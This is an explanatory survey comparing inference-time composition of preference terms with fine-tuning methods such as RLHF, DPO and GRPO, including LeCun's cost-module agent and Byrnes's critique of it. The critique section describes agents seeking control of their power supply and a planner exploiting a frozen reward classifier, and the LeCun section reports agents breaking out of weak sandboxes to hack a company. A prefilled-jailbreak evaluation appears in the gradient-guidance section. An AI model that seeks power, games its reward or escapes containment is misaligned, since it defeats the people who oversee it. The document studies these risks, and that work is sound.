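# Keeping preferences separate from a base model: composition at inference time compared with fine-tuning

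## Base models, preferences and the two ways of joining them

A generative model is a program that produces text, images or other data resembling the data it was trained on. Developers have two ways of making such a model follow human preferences. Fine-tuning trains the model further, which builds the preferences into its weights, the numbers (billions of them in a large model) that determine what it computes. Composition leaves the weights unchanged and adds the preferences as separate terms each time the model generates output. Today's chatbots rely mainly on fine-tuning. Researchers in AI alignment, the field concerned with making AI systems behave as people intend, disagree about which approach makes a model easier to inspect and correct.

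Mathematically, the usual form of fine-tuning and the simplest form of composition aim at the same probability distribution over outputs, which narrows the disagreement. They differ in how closely they reach it, how much computation they need, when that computation happens, and who still has the base model and the preferences as separate parts afterwards.

### What a base model does

A base model is the pretrained generative model before anyone has applied preferences to it. In the case of language, it works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software draws one token according to those probabilities, appends it and repeats. The probability of a whole text y, made of tokens y1 to yT, is therefore a product of the single steps:

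p0(y) = p0(y1) · p0(y2 | y1) · … · p0(yT | y1, …, yT−1)

Pretraining adjusts a model's weights to make the tokens that came next in a huge collection of text more probable. Korbak (2024), in *Aligning language models with human preferences*, points out that this objective conflicts with what people want, since internet text contains insults, private data and falsehoods, and a model trained to imitate it will reproduce them. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give the example of a misconception held by half the population. A good model should have information about the misconception, but people don't want it to assert the misconception in half of its answers on the subject.

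Base models and models fine-tuned on preferences also differ in ordinary use. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, compares two models' responses to the unfinished sentence "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base, a pretrained model from Meta, answers George W. Bush, then continues with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order, plant breeders' rights and the calendar of 2009. Tülu 3 405B, whose further training included fine-tuning on preferences, names Bush, gives the dates of his two terms and stops.

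Diffusion models most often generate images and video. During training, the developer takes a clean image x0, mixes in random noise ε to get a noisy image xt = αt·x0 + σt·ε, and trains a network to predict the noise. αt and σt set how much image and how much noise there is at level t. To generate an image, the software starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time. Dai and Du (2026) show in *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* that the best possible noise prediction is the score multiplied by −σt. The score is the gradient of the log-density, which points in the direction in which a small change to the noisy image raises its probability fastest.

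At each step, a language model outputs explicit token probabilities, while a diffusion model outputs a direction, called the score. A preference term therefore has to change the probabilities in a language model and add to the score in a diffusion model. Classifier-free guidance is the best-known example of adding to the score.

### Turning preferences into a reward

Developers can use a preference once they have a way to give each output a numerical score, such as a hand-written rule, a classifier for offensive language or a set of software tests. For the vaguer qualities that people want from a chatbot, developers usually learn the score from comparisons, because people find it easier to pick the better of two answers than to write a perfect one or grade answers on a scale.

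Rafailov and colleagues describe the standard procedure. A model produces two answers to the same prompt, and a human labeller picks one. The developer then assumes that each answer y has a hidden reward r(y) and that the choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons:

P(y1 preferred to y2) = exp(r(y1)) / [exp(r(y1)) + exp(r(y2))]

If two answers have equal rewards, each has a 50% chance of being chosen. With a reward gap of 1, the answer with the higher reward has a 73% chance, and with a gap of 2 it has an 88% chance. The reward model is a neural network, often a copy of the language model with one extra layer that outputs a single number. Training adjusts it until these probabilities fit the recorded choices as well as possible.

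The formula depends only on differences between rewards, so adding the same constant to the rewards of all answers to a prompt changes nothing, and a reward of zero has no special meaning. The reward also only approximates what people want, and it is learned from people who do not always agree. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, cite agreement rates between labellers of 68% and 72% in two well-known studies. A bad reward model is equally bad whether the developer trains against it or adds it at inference time.

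### Energies, normalisers and products

The common language for both approaches comes from physics. An energy E(y) is a score that is low for favoured outputs, and it defines a probability distribution by

p(y) = exp(−E(y)) / Z

The normaliser Z is the sum of exp(−E(y)) over every possible output y, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to one. Adding a constant to the energy multiplies exp(−E(y)) and Z by the same factor, so the distribution does not change.

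The normaliser is a sum over all possible texts, and nobody can compute it directly because there are too many of them. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^470 texts of 100 tokens. Language models avoid this problem by normalising over the vocabulary one token at a time. This works for the base model because its developers trained it in that form, but it does not automatically work for the base model combined with something else.

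Any base model has an energy, namely −log p0(y). A reward r has one too: at temperature λ it is −r(y)/λ. Since exp(−E1 − E2) equals exp(−E1) · exp(−E2), adding two energies multiplies the corresponding probabilities, up to the normaliser. Adding the reward's energy to the base model's gives the tilted distribution:

p*(y) = p0(y) · exp(r(y)/λ) / Z

Here Z is the sum of p0(y) · exp(r(y)/λ) over all outputs y, and 1/λ is the strength of the preference. When the strength is zero, the exponential equals one for every output, so the result is the base distribution p0.

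Multiplication behaves like a logical "and". An output needs both a reasonable probability under the base model and a reasonable reward, and a very low value of either can rule it out. Averaging two distributions would behave like "or", keeping outputs that either one favoured. Korbak and colleagues illustrate the extreme case of a preference, a prohibition, with a dialogue system that must never curse. Multiplying the probability of every text containing a curse by zero, and of every other text by one, removes the texts with curses and leaves the rest in their old proportions to one another.

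Several preferences combine in the same way, by multiplying in a factor exp(rk(y)/λk) for each reward rk, with its own temperature λk. Dai and Du warn that terms that different people trained separately have no common scale, so somebody must choose the weights when combining them. The outputs on which all the terms agree can also form a small region that is hard to find by sampling.

### An example with three answers

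Suppose a prompt has only three possible answers, A, B and C, and the base model gives them probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. A helpfulness term gives them rewards of 0, 1 and 2, so the base model's least likely answer is also the most helpful. With λ = 1, the weights before normalising are 0.6 · 1, 0.3 · 2.718 and 0.1 · 7.389, which add up to Z = 2.154. Dividing by Z gives the tilted probabilities. Now suppose C is also dangerous, and a second term gives it a harm reward of −2.

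| Answer | Base probability | Helpfulness reward | Tilted by helpfulness | Harm reward | Tilted by both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0 | 0.28 | 0 | 0.40 |
| B | 0.3 | 1 | 0.38 | 0 | 0.54 |
| C | 0.1 | 2 | 0.34 | −2 | 0.07 |

The harm term cancels C's helpfulness bonus, so C's weight drops back to 0.1. C still ends up below its base probability because B keeps its bonus, which raises the normaliser, the total by which all three weights are divided. Preference terms therefore interact through the normaliser even when they apply to different answers. Deleting both terms restores the base probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 exactly.

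The probabilities depend heavily on the temperature, λ. With helpfulness alone, they become about 0.07, 0.27 and 0.66 at λ = 0.5. At λ = 0.1, the probability of C is more than 99.9%.

Rejection sampling, the simplest kind of composition, draws from the tilted distribution without changing the base model. The software draws an answer from the base model and keeps it with probability exp((r − 2)/λ), where 2 is the highest possible reward. At λ = 1, it keeps A 14% of the time, B 37% of the time and C always. If it rejects an answer, it draws again. The accepted answers follow the helpfulness-tilted distribution exactly. Each one takes 3.4 draws on average here, but on real tasks, where a high reward may be very rare, the number can become enormous.

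### Why fine-tuning has the same target

Korbak and colleagues explain why training a language model only to maximise reward goes wrong, even when the reward is perfect. The model with the highest average reward puts all its probability on the single best output and never produces anything else. They call this distribution collapse, and report that researchers have seen versions of it, as repetitive and less fluent text, in tasks including translation, summarisation, story generation, dialogue and code generation.

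The remedy is a penalty for moving away from the base model. The usual measure of the distance is the KL divergence (after Kullback and Leibler). For a distribution q and a distribution p it is the average, over outputs drawn from q, of log(q(y)/p(y)). It is zero when the two are identical and positive otherwise, and swapping q and p generally changes its value. The developer then looks for the distribution q that maximises

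J(q) = (expected reward under q) − λ · KL(q ‖ p0)

The best q turns out to be the tilted distribution, and the proof takes three steps.

1. Write J as a single average over outputs drawn from q, of r(y) − λ·log(q(y)/p0(y)).
2. Solve the definition of the tilted distribution for the reward, which gives r(y) = λ·log(p*(y)/p0(y)) + λ·log Z.
3. Put this into the first expression. The p0 terms cancel, and what remains is J(q) = λ·log Z − λ·KL(q ‖ p*).

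The first part, λ·log Z, does not depend on q. The second is a penalty that is zero only when q equals the tilted distribution p*, so p* is the unique best choice.

The example with three answers shows this, using helpfulness alone and λ = 1. The unchanged base model has an expected reward of 0.5 and no penalty, for a total of 0.5. Always answering C gives a reward of 2 but a KL divergence of 2.30, for a total of −0.30. The tilted distribution has an expected reward of 1.065 and a penalty of 0.297, for a total of about 0.77, which is log Z.

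The last line of the proof also covers fine-tuning. A developer who fine-tunes can choose only a distribution pθ that some setting of the weights can produce. Maximising J over the weights is then the same as minimising KL(pθ ‖ p*), the divergence of the trained model from the tilted distribution. Korbak and colleagues and Dai and Du both derive this result. Fine-tuning is therefore a form of amortisation, in which the developer does the search once, during training, so that a single ordinary draw from the model is enough later.

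Korbak and colleagues describe the tilted distribution as a Bayesian update. The base model is the prior belief, the reward is the new evidence, and the tilted distribution is the posterior, or updated belief. If the reward is the log-probability that a text is inoffensive and λ is 1, the tilted distribution is exactly the base model conditioned on being inoffensive. Fine-tuning and the methods that act during generation are then two families of techniques for approximating the same posterior. Either can fail because the reward does not capture what people want, which makes the target wrong, or because the system approximates the right target poorly. The first problem affects both approaches equally, so a comparison between them has to focus mostly on the second.

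The equivalence concerns the objective, and real training only approximates the optimum. Dai and Du note that minimising the KL divergence in this direction tends to be mode-seeking, so a model that cannot match the target exactly may concentrate on a few of its high-probability regions and drop the rest. Practical algorithms also alter the objective. GRPO, a common reinforcement-learning algorithm, divides rewards by their spread within each group of answers to the same prompt, which in effect gives every prompt its own strength. Korbak and colleagues concede that the Bayesian account does not explain some experimental regularities, such as the roughly linear growth of reward with the square root of the KL divergence, and that it offers little help in choosing training settings.

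### RLHF, DPO and the implicit reward

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) made this objective famous. It has three steps: fine-tune the base model on example answers until it can respond to instructions, train a reward model on human comparisons, and then have the fine-tuned model generate answers, score them with the reward model and adjust the fine-tuned model's weights to raise the score minus the KL penalty. By Lambert's account, the recipe behind InstructGPT, OpenAI's forerunner of ChatGPT, used on the order of 10,000 examples for the first step, 33,000 prompts for the second and 31,000 for the third. The penalty normally measures distance from the model produced by the first step, so the "base" in the formula has in practice already had some fine-tuning. RLHF is now one stage among several. Tülu 3, which has a fully published recipe, used about a million instruction examples,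 then about a million preference pairs, then reinforcement learning on some 10,000 prompts with answers that a program can check. Modern models go through many such rounds, and the formula for the tilted distribution describes the preference stage better than the whole process.

Rafailov and colleagues introduced direct preference optimisation (DPO), which aims for the same optimum without a separate reward model and without generating text during training. It starts from the second step of the proof above, in which the reward equals λ·log(p*(y)/p0(y)) plus λ·log Z. The intractable λ·log Z term is the same for every answer to a given prompt, so it cancels in the Bradley–Terry formula, which uses only differences between rewards. The probability of a human choice can then be written in terms of the trained model and the reference model alone. The developer can therefore train the language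 model directly on the comparisons, raising the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, most strongly for pairs that the model currently ranks wrongly. In tests on sentiment, summarisation and dialogue with models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO did as well as or better than RLHF with PPO, the reinforcement-learning algorithm then in standard use. Writing three years later, Lambert finds DPO far simpler but judges that methods based on reinforcement learning still perform better.

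DPO contributes the idea of an implicit reward, λ·log(pθ(y)/p0(y)), which measures the preference that fine-tuning has added by comparing the model's probabilities before and after training. It can be computed for any fine-tuned model, whatever the training method, if both sets of probabilities are available. If training had matched the helpfulness-tilted distribution exactly, the implicit rewards of A, B and C would be −0.77, 0.23 and 1.23, which are the original 0, 1 and 2 minus log Z. The gaps between them are unchanged, so fine-tuning preserves the information about what it favours, at least for answers to a single prompt. Implicit rewards can't be compared across prompts, because log Z is unknown and varies from prompt to prompt.

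The implicit reward cannot be split back into the separate preference terms. Suppose training had reached the distribution tilted by both terms. The implicit rewards for A, B and C would then be −0.42, 0.58 and −0.42. A and C are equal, but A has no preference attached to it, while C has a helpfulness bonus of 2 and a harm penalty of 2 that cancel. An inspector would need the two separate terms to see this difference, because the base and fine-tuned models show only the terms' combined effect.

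### Three properties in dispute

Advocates of composition usually credit it with three properties. It has all three by construction in the three-answer example, because each term is a short list of numbers and Z is a sum of three numbers. In practice, the terms are often neural networks and there are far too many possible outputs to list, so how well each property holds must be tested empirically.

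A preference term is **auditable** if people can establish what it favours by examining it apart from the base model. For example, scoring the three answers with the harm term alone gives −2 for C and 0 for the other two. Storing a term in a separate file doesn't guarantee that it is auditable, because a separate reward model with billions of weights may be as hard to interpret as the language model.

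A term is **adjustable** if its strength can change without retraining. In the example, halving the harm term raises C from 0.07 to 0.16 and requires only redoing the arithmetic. In ordinary fine-tuning, the developer fixes λ before training, and changing it requires another training run or some way of approximating one.

A term is **reversible** if removing it restores the earlier model. Developers who fine-tune can also go back if they kept the old weights, but they lose everything the model has learned since. Withdrawing one preference while keeping the others is a harder test. In the example, removing the harm term and keeping the helpfulness term restores the earlier values of 0.28, 0.38 and 0.34 exactly. A developer who had trained both preferences into one set of weights would have no separate harm term to remove.

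## The case for keeping preferences as separate terms

The best-developed argument for composition is about training data. Suppose a chatbot's answers can vary in language, length, formality, reading level and caution, with four settings for each. A developer who trains one model on all five attributes jointly faces 4^5 = 1,024 combinations, and needs examples from enough of these combinations for the model to handle the rest. Training a separate term for each setting of each attribute takes only 5 · 4 = 20 terms. A sixth attribute would raise the totals to 4,096 combinations and 24 terms. In Dai and Du's general version, which has K attributes with M values each, a joint model must learn from enough of the M^K combinations, while composition needs K·M terms.

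These totals overstate the practical gap, because a joint model can infer something about one combination from others. A model that has seen short answers in French and formal answers in English may well manage a short, formal answer in French. But Du and Kaelbling (2024), in *Compositional Generative Modeling*, point out that internet data is very uneven, so many combinations hardly occur in it. Their position paper urges researchers to build large generative systems out of smaller models instead of scaling up single ones. If four variables have ten values each, learning their joint distribution takes on the order of 10,000 samples. If two are independent of everything else, learning the pieces separately takes on the order of 10 + 10 + 100 = 120.

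Du and Kaelbling's own experiments are small. In a simulated maze, a model assembled from short stretches of movement predicted paths from new starting points more accurately than a single model of whole paths, when both had little data. The maze suits the method because the position and velocity at each step depend only on the previous position and velocity and the force applied. They also report that five copies of GPT-3.5 scored 58% on a mathematics benchmark, against 55% for the larger GPT-4. Each score has a margin of error of nearly three points either way, and the copies exchanged text rather than multiplying their probabilities, so this result is weak evidence for multiplying probabilities.

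Du and Kaelbling also make two claims that matter more for alignment. They say that different institutions could build the parts separately, and that each small model would be "significantly easier to understand and monitor" than one large one while the system runs. They do not test either claim experimentally. If the claims hold, a regulator or a user group could write its own preference term, and perhaps keep it when the developer replaces the base model. Compositional preference models apply the same idea within the reward, building it from scores for named features.

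### When the multiplication is valid

Dai and Du derive the product from Bayes' rule. Let c1 to cn be conditions on an output y, such as "formal" or "short". Then

p(y | c1, …, cn) ∝ p0(y) · [p(y | c1)/p0(y)] · … · [p(y | cn)/p0(y)]

Each ratio is proportional to p(ci | y), the probability that output y meets condition ci, so each condition contributes one classifier. The base distribution p0 appears only once. Du and Kaelbling's formula for long image descriptions doesn't divide by p0. It multiplies the distributions for three sentences directly, which in effect cubes p0 and favours images that were already common.

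The derivation rests on two assumptions. The first is that c1 to cn are independent of one another once the output is known. This is true when each is a plain fact about the output, such as its length, but it can fail when they are human judgements. A hurried rater may wrongly mark a text as both clear and accurate, and multiplying the two labels then counts the same error twice.

Dai and Du's other condition is that each term must be accurate on the outputs that the combination makes likely. Suppose a developer trains a politeness term on ordinary letters and combines it with a term that favours refusing dangerous requests. The product concentrates on polite refusals, but the letters may have contained very few of those. Composition is meant to reach combinations that nobody trained on, so how far it generalises depends on how accurate each term is on outputs for which it had little training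 data.

### And, or and not

Adding energies is one of several operations that Dai and Du describe. Take an idealised energy that is 0 for outputs in a set and a large number C for all others. Let A be the answers in French, let B be the answers under 100 words, and set C to 10. Arithmetic on the two energies then does the work of logic:

| Operation | Formula | Short and French | French only | Short only | Neither |
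|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | EA + EB | 0 | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| A or B | −log(exp(−EA) + exp(−EB)) | −0.7 | 0 | 0 | 9.3 |
| B and not A | EB − EA + C | 10 | 20 | 0 | 10 |

Outputs that satisfy the expression have low energy. Every operation returns another energy, so a developer can nest operations, for instance to ask for "short, and either French or Spanish, and not rude". Dai and Du show faces generated from nested expressions like this, using energies trained separately on single attributes of celebrity photographs.

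Learned energies do not always combine this neatly. An unknown constant in either energy does not affect the result of "and". With "or", a constant added to one energy changes how often the system picks that alternative, so the developer has to estimate the normalisers. "Not" can fail to produce a probability distribution at all. For example, subtracting the energy of one bell curve from that of another with the same width and centre gives a flat line, which cannot be normalised over all numbers. For bell curves with a common centre, subtraction works only if the unwanted distribution is wide enough compared with the wanted one, or if the developer subtracts only a fraction of the unwanted distribution's energy.

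### Adding a requirement to a plan

Dai and Du write that "a new requirement is a new energy term", and their clearest example is a robot planning a route. A plan τ is a sequence of states s and actions a, and its energy is a sum of four parts:

E(τ) = −Σ log P(st+1 | st, at) − Σ log π0(at | st) − (1/λ) Σ r(st, at) − (1/λ) rT(sT)

The robot's planning problem has four parts. The first is the dynamics, or how the world responds to actions. The second is the behaviour prior, which gives higher probability to actions that resemble past demonstrations. The third contains the rewards and penalties at each step, including an energy term for each obstacle, and the fourth scores how close the robot ends up to its goal. The dynamics can come from a simulator, the prior from recordings, and the goal and obstacles from whoever sets the task. One common planning method draws many candidate action sequences,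 simulates each, and averages them with weights proportional to exp(reward/λ). The robot carries out the first action and then plans again.

Suppose there are three routes to the goal, with energies of 0, 1 and 2 under the behaviour prior. Their probabilities are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. When an obstacle appears on the first route, the developer adds an energy of 5 to plans that hit it, without retraining anything, and the probabilities become 0.01, 0.72 and 0.27. If a second obstacle with the same energy blocks the second route, the probability of the open third route rises to 0.94. The first route also rises, to 0.05, because the second route is now penalised too. An energy of 5 makes collisions less likely, but only an infinite energy would rule them out.

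Dai and Du report that this has worked on more than toy examples. Luo and colleagues trained a diffusion model on mazes with six obstacles, then planned in mazes with more obstacles by adding the energies for different groups of them. For puzzles, Oarga and Du trained energies on single constraints, such as two connected points on a graph needing different colours, and summed them to solve larger problems than any in training. On most of the benchmarks, the sums beat solvers trained end to end. But adding separately trained energies can create false low points, so Oarga and Du also allow for fine-tuning the sum on complete solutions.

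The method has two drawbacks. A planner has to search at every decision, whereas a trained policy acts in a single pass. When outcomes are uncertain, the formula also reweights whole trajectories, including the parts that the robot does not control. It therefore favours plans that would go well if the robot were lucky, unless the planner holds the real dynamics fixed.

### Separating what to aim for from how to reach it

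Most human preferences, unlike obstacles and colourings, are hard to specify, and advocates argue that keeping them separate makes problems easier to diagnose. Korbak and colleagues divide alignment into modelling, which defines the distribution people want, and inference, which draws samples from it. They borrow the division from probabilistic programming, where a user writes a model and uses a general-purpose algorithm to answer questions about it. They write that it is "hard to overstate how useful" this separation could be, since the choice of target does not depend on the method for approximating it.

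A chatbot that must never curse can have a term that gives a text 0 if it contains a curse and 1 otherwise. If a user reports a curse, the developer can run the term on the offending text. A result of 1 means the detector missed the word, so the target was wrong and the detector needs repair. A result of 0 means the target was right and the sampler let a forbidden text through. Without an explicit term, the developer has only the bad output, and it is much harder to tell which repair to make.

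This is a good argument for writing the target down but a weaker one for composition, because a developer who fine-tunes and keeps the reward model can run the same test. Korbak and colleagues discuss Generative Distributional Control, which starts from an explicit target distribution and then trains the model's weights towards it. With composition, though, the developer tests the same term that acts on the output. After fine-tuning, the reward model is a record of the target used in training, and later rounds of training may have moved the model away from that target.

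Korbak gives another reason to value the base model as a distinct component. Developers will never be certain that they have the right reward, and a capable system may find unexpected ways to maximise a wrong one. Human text contains much unstated information about what people find acceptable, so staying close to it could keep a system's behaviour understandable and prevent actions that no human would consider. Korbak also expects evidence about preferences to keep arriving, with each stage's result serving as the starting point for the next. Separate terms suit this process because developers can add them one at a time. However, Korbak's thesis mostly develops ways of training preferences into weights.

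### LeCun's cost modules

The most ambitious version of the case makes separation the basis of an entire agent. Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on deep learning and was for about 12 years Meta's chief AI scientist. LeCun (2022), in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, proposes a system in which a world model predicts what will happen and a separate cost module scores how bad it would be. The total cost of a state s is

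C(s) = u1·IC1(s) + … + uk·ICk(s) + v1·TC1(s) + … + vl·TCl(s)

The IC terms are intrinsic costs, which the designers fix. LeCun's examples include damage to a robot, low battery, dangerous surroundings, and the pain of nearby humans. The TC terms are trainable and predict future intrinsic cost, so the agent does not have to simulate the distant future each time. To act, the agent proposes a sequence of actions, runs the world model forward, adds up the costs of the predicted states, and adjusts the actions until the total is low. LeCun notes that the cost modules amount to log factors in a probabilistic model, so adding a cost means multiplying by another factor, as in Dai and Du's planner.

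LeCun argues that an objective is much simpler to engineer than a complete behaviour, and more robust, because the agent can find new ways to meet the objective when conditions change. LeCun says the intrinsic costs "must be immutable" to prevent drift towards bad behaviour. By 2024 the proposal was called objective-driven AI. In the Harvard lecture *Objective-Driven AI*, LeCun (2024) presented it as a route to systems that can reason and plan "yet are steerable and safe".

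Making the intrinsic costs immutable may not be enough to keep the agent safe, because a module called the configurator sets the weights u and v for each task and could give an immutable cost very little weight. Immutability also conflicts with the adjustability and reversibility that advocates of composition usually promise. LeCun wants neither learning nor outside modification to change the intrinsic costs, which would protect them from tampering but would also prevent anyone from adjusting or reversing them once the agent is running.

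LeCun's agent also relies partly on amortisation. Because planning is slow, it trains a fast policy to imitate the planner's results. The costs shape this policy during training, but when the policy acts alone, the agent no longer evaluates each action against them.

### Objections and replies

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, wrote the most detailed criticism, *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2023). Byrnes accepts that the architecture might lead to controllable AI, but only if somebody works out what to put in the intrinsic cost, which he says nobody knows how to do. He argues that some of LeCun's suggestions would make the AI harder to control. An agent that minimises hunger, meaning low battery, has a reason to secure its own power supply in case humans decline to recharge it. Drives to avoid pain and satisfy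 curiosity give it similar reasons to seek control.

The terms meant to make the agent kind have a different problem. Byrnes guesses that a designer might build them by having people label video frames for whether nearby humans are happy, in pain or offering praise, then training a classifier on the labels and freezing it. Such a classifier might give its highest score to a room of people strapped to beds, on heroin drips, thanking the robot. The planner also searches for whatever scores well, so it will tend to find inputs that the frozen classifier gets wrong. The trainable costs add more error because they must estimate the intrinsic cost of situations unlike any in the agent's past.

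Byrnes responds to some obvious objections. Leaving out hunger, pain and curiosity may not solve the problem, because an agent may need curiosity to learn at all, and even a goal such as designing a better solar cell gives it reasons to acquire resources. Humans have all three drives and often cooperate, but they also have drives towards kindness, which nobody yet knows how to write as code. LeCun's paper only sketches each component of its vision, but Byrnes answers that anyone proposing to engineer a new intelligent species would first have to settle whether it cares about humans.

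In Korbak's terms, this is an objection to the target, and it would apply equally to a reward trained into weights. An advocate of separation can reasonably reply that explicit costs at least let a designer see where the missing piece belongs. But the objection applies more strongly to LeCun's agent than to a tilted language model, because the agent minimises its cost outright. No term in the sum keeps its plans close to human behaviour unless a designer adds one, such as the behaviour prior in Dai and Du's planner.

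LeCun's public replies to safety worries in 2026 are about engineering. In *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (2026), Forlini asked him about recent incidents with AI agents, including one in July in which OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face. LeCun called the incidents "totally preventable" and blamed badly designed sandboxes, the enclosures meant to contain the agents. According to 金融界's *图灵奖得主杨立昆：AI下一阶段突破将来自世界模型* (2026), he said again at a meeting in Seoul on 12 October that better architecture and safety engineering can control such risks. In neither reply did he say what the intrinsic costs should contain. He also told Forlini that the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do", which is close to Byrnes's worry about agents that faithfully pursue a badly chosen objective.

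LeCun left Meta in late 2025 and now chairs AI Labs, a company that Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026) describes as having $1.03 billion in backing. Its public pitch centres on the world model. Dina (2026), in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*, reports that LeCun considers large language models a dead end. In Seoul, he argued that AI can prove theorems while robots still struggle with chores that a ten-year-old manages untrained. Tech Times reports that May 2026 preprints from LeCun's circle found current world models still brittle. The cost modules score predicted states, so if a prediction is wrong, even a well-chosen cost can lead the system to accept a harmful plan.

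## The case for training preferences into the weights

A composed system uses extra computation to apply its preferences every time it answers. Suppose the preference is a pass/fail check, such as a set of software tests, and the base model's answers pass with probability p. Rejection sampling then takes an average of 1/p draws for each answer it delivers, or 100 draws at a pass rate of 1%. A developer who fine-tunes does most of this searching once, during training. Advocates of fine-tuning also argue that training can reach answers the base model almost never gives, and that a preference has to be part of the model to guide planning and long reasoning.

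### When training pays for itself

One way to turn search into training is to keep its results. In rejection-sampling fine-tuning, which Dai and Du describe, the developer draws several answers to each prompt, discards those that fail the check and trains the model on the rest. Let T be the total cost of training, measured in draws, and let q be the fine-tuned model's pass rate. Fine-tuning becomes the cheaper option after n answers, where

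n = T / (1/p − 1/q)

Suppose a base model has a pass rate of 1% and a developer wants 20,000 passing answers to train on. Collecting them takes 2 million draws. If the training itself uses as much compute as another million draws, T is 3 million. If the fine-tuned model then passes half the time, it needs 2 draws per passing answer instead of 100. The developer saves 98 draws on each answer and breaks even after about 30,600 answers. A service that answers 100,000 questions a day reaches that number in a little over seven hours.

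The advantage of training shrinks when the base model is already good. If the pass rate is 50% before training and 90% after, collecting the examples takes only 40,000 draws, but each answer then saves less than one draw, so breaking even takes about 1.2 million answers. That count restarts whenever the preference changes. Training will almost certainly save computation overall for a rule that applies to every customer for a year, but never for a preference that one user wants for an afternoon.

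The calculation assumes that the developer keeps running the check after fine-tuning. Without the check, the fine-tuned model in the first example needs only one draw per answer, but half of its answers fail. Rejection sampling never returns a failing answer, provided the check is right.

### Answers the base model rarely gives

Composition cannot produce an answer that has zero probability under the base model. Language models give nearly every text some probability above zero, so the limit in practice is the number of samples needed. A good answer that the base model produces once in a billion samples still has some probability under the tilted distribution, but it is impractical to find by sampling.

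*Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* (Lin and Zhang, 2026) raises this objection against rejection sampling and best-of-N, which generates N answers and returns the one with the highest reward. Lin and Zhang write that if the base model rarely produces aligned answers, "search alone cannot recover them". Their own method still leaves the weights unchanged. While the language model writes, the method measures how uncertain the next token is. At uncertain points, it uses the gradient of a reward model to choose a token that should raise the reward, inserts it and lets the language model continue. It tries this a few times and keeps the continuation with the highest reward.

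Lin and Zhang tested the method on harmful requests where the attacker had already written the opening words of a compliant answer. The attack worked on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct 54% of the time. Choosing the best of 64 answers cut this to 34%, and gradient guidance cut it to 26%. In a separate comparison, removing only the gradient raised the rate from 26% to 38%, so the gradient found refusals that plain search missed. The coverage limit therefore applies less strictly to composition in general than to methods that only sample answers and select among them. Gradient guidance was also faster than best-of-64 on a benchmark with long answers, taking 367 minutes per 100 questions against 1,293. But even with guidance, the attack still succeeded about a quarter of the time, and on a 3-billion-parameter model with a weaker reward model the rate fell only from 68% to 59%.

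### Power sampling

Karan and Du (2025) reply differently in *Reasoning with Sampling*, arguing that base models can do more than ordinary sampling reveals. They sample from the power distribution, proportional to p0(y)^α, which is a tilted distribution whose reward is the base model's own log-probability, at a strength of α − 1. With α = 4, the value they use, a text twice as probable as another becomes 16 times as probable.

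Lowering the temperature of each token separately, the usual way to make a model's output less random, gives a different result from the power distribution. In an example from Dai and Du, token A leads to a single completion with probability 0.4, and token B leads to three completions with probability 0.2 each. With α = 2, the power distribution squares each completion's probability before adding, which gives A a weight of 0.16 and B a weight of 0.12. It therefore favors A, the token that leads to the most probable completion. Low-temperature sampling adds before squaring, which gives weights of 0.16 and 0.36 and favors B.

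Karan and Du approximate the power distribution because it can't be sampled directly. Their software writes the answer in blocks of 192 tokens and tries ten revisions after each block. For each revision, it picks a random earlier position, rewrites everything from there, and decides whether to keep the new version using only the probabilities of the two versions. The comparison below is with a model trained on competition mathematics using GRPO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm. All the scores use Qwen2.5-Math-7B as the base model.

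| Method | MATH500 (competition mathematics) | HumanEval (programming) | GPQA (science) | AlpacaEval 2.0 (general helpfulness) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 49.6% | 32.9% | 27.8% | 1.61 |
| Low temperature | 69.0% | 51.2% | 35.3% | 2.09 |
| Power sampling | 74.8% | 57.3% | 38.9% | 2.88 |
| GRPO | 78.5% | 53.7% | 39.9% | 2.38 |

Power sampling comes within four points of GRPO in mathematics, the subject used for GRPO's training, and beats it on programming and general helpfulness. Low temperature alone accounts for 19 of the 25 points gained in mathematics. The widest margin in the paper, 73% against 13% on HumanEval with Phi-3.5-mini, is less impressive than it looks because GRPO had lowered that model's score from 21%.

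Power sampling generates about 8.8 times as many tokens as ordinary sampling. One pass of GRPO over the 7,500 training problems, at a typical 16 attempts each, generates 120,000 answers. Power sampling generates the same number of extra tokens after about 15,300 answers, although the compute for updating the weights and any further passes would move the break-even point later. Power sampling's total grows with the square of the answer's length, so at the same settings, an answer ten times as long would take about 88 times as many tokens as ordinary sampling of an answer that length. *Sample Where You Struggle* (Guo, Guo and colleagues, 2026) cut the running time by a factor of up to 12.6 by rewriting mainly around uncertain tokens, and reached 75.8% on MATH500 with the same model.

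The result did not hold up on harder problems. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) applied power sampling to Qwen3-4B-Base and compared it with a version of the model trained by GRPO. On MATH500, power sampling raised accuracy from 71.1% to 73.5%, while GRPO reached 84.4%. On the 2024 AIME, a much harder competition, power sampling scored 9.6%, ordinary sampling 10.0% and GRPO 23.1%. Always taking the most probable token scored 16.7%. Power sampling also roughly doubled the share of AIME answers that ended in repetition, to 13%.

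Zhang and colleagues then ran the base model and the trained model side by side on 120 AIME problems. The base model wrote each solution, but wherever the two models' most probable next tokens differed, the software used the trained model's token. These substitutions occurred at about 4% of positions and recovered 90.5% of the gain from training. Just forcing the base model to begin with "Alright", the trained model's usual opening, recovered 35% of the gain. So the base model could write nearly all of a good solution, but training corrected the few important token choices that sharpening its probabilities did not.

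The mixture of the two models is itself a kind of composition, and it beat the trained model in one respect. Given 256 attempts per problem, it solved 67.5% of the problems, compared with 61.4% for the trained model. However, the mixture requires training one of the models and then running both at every step.

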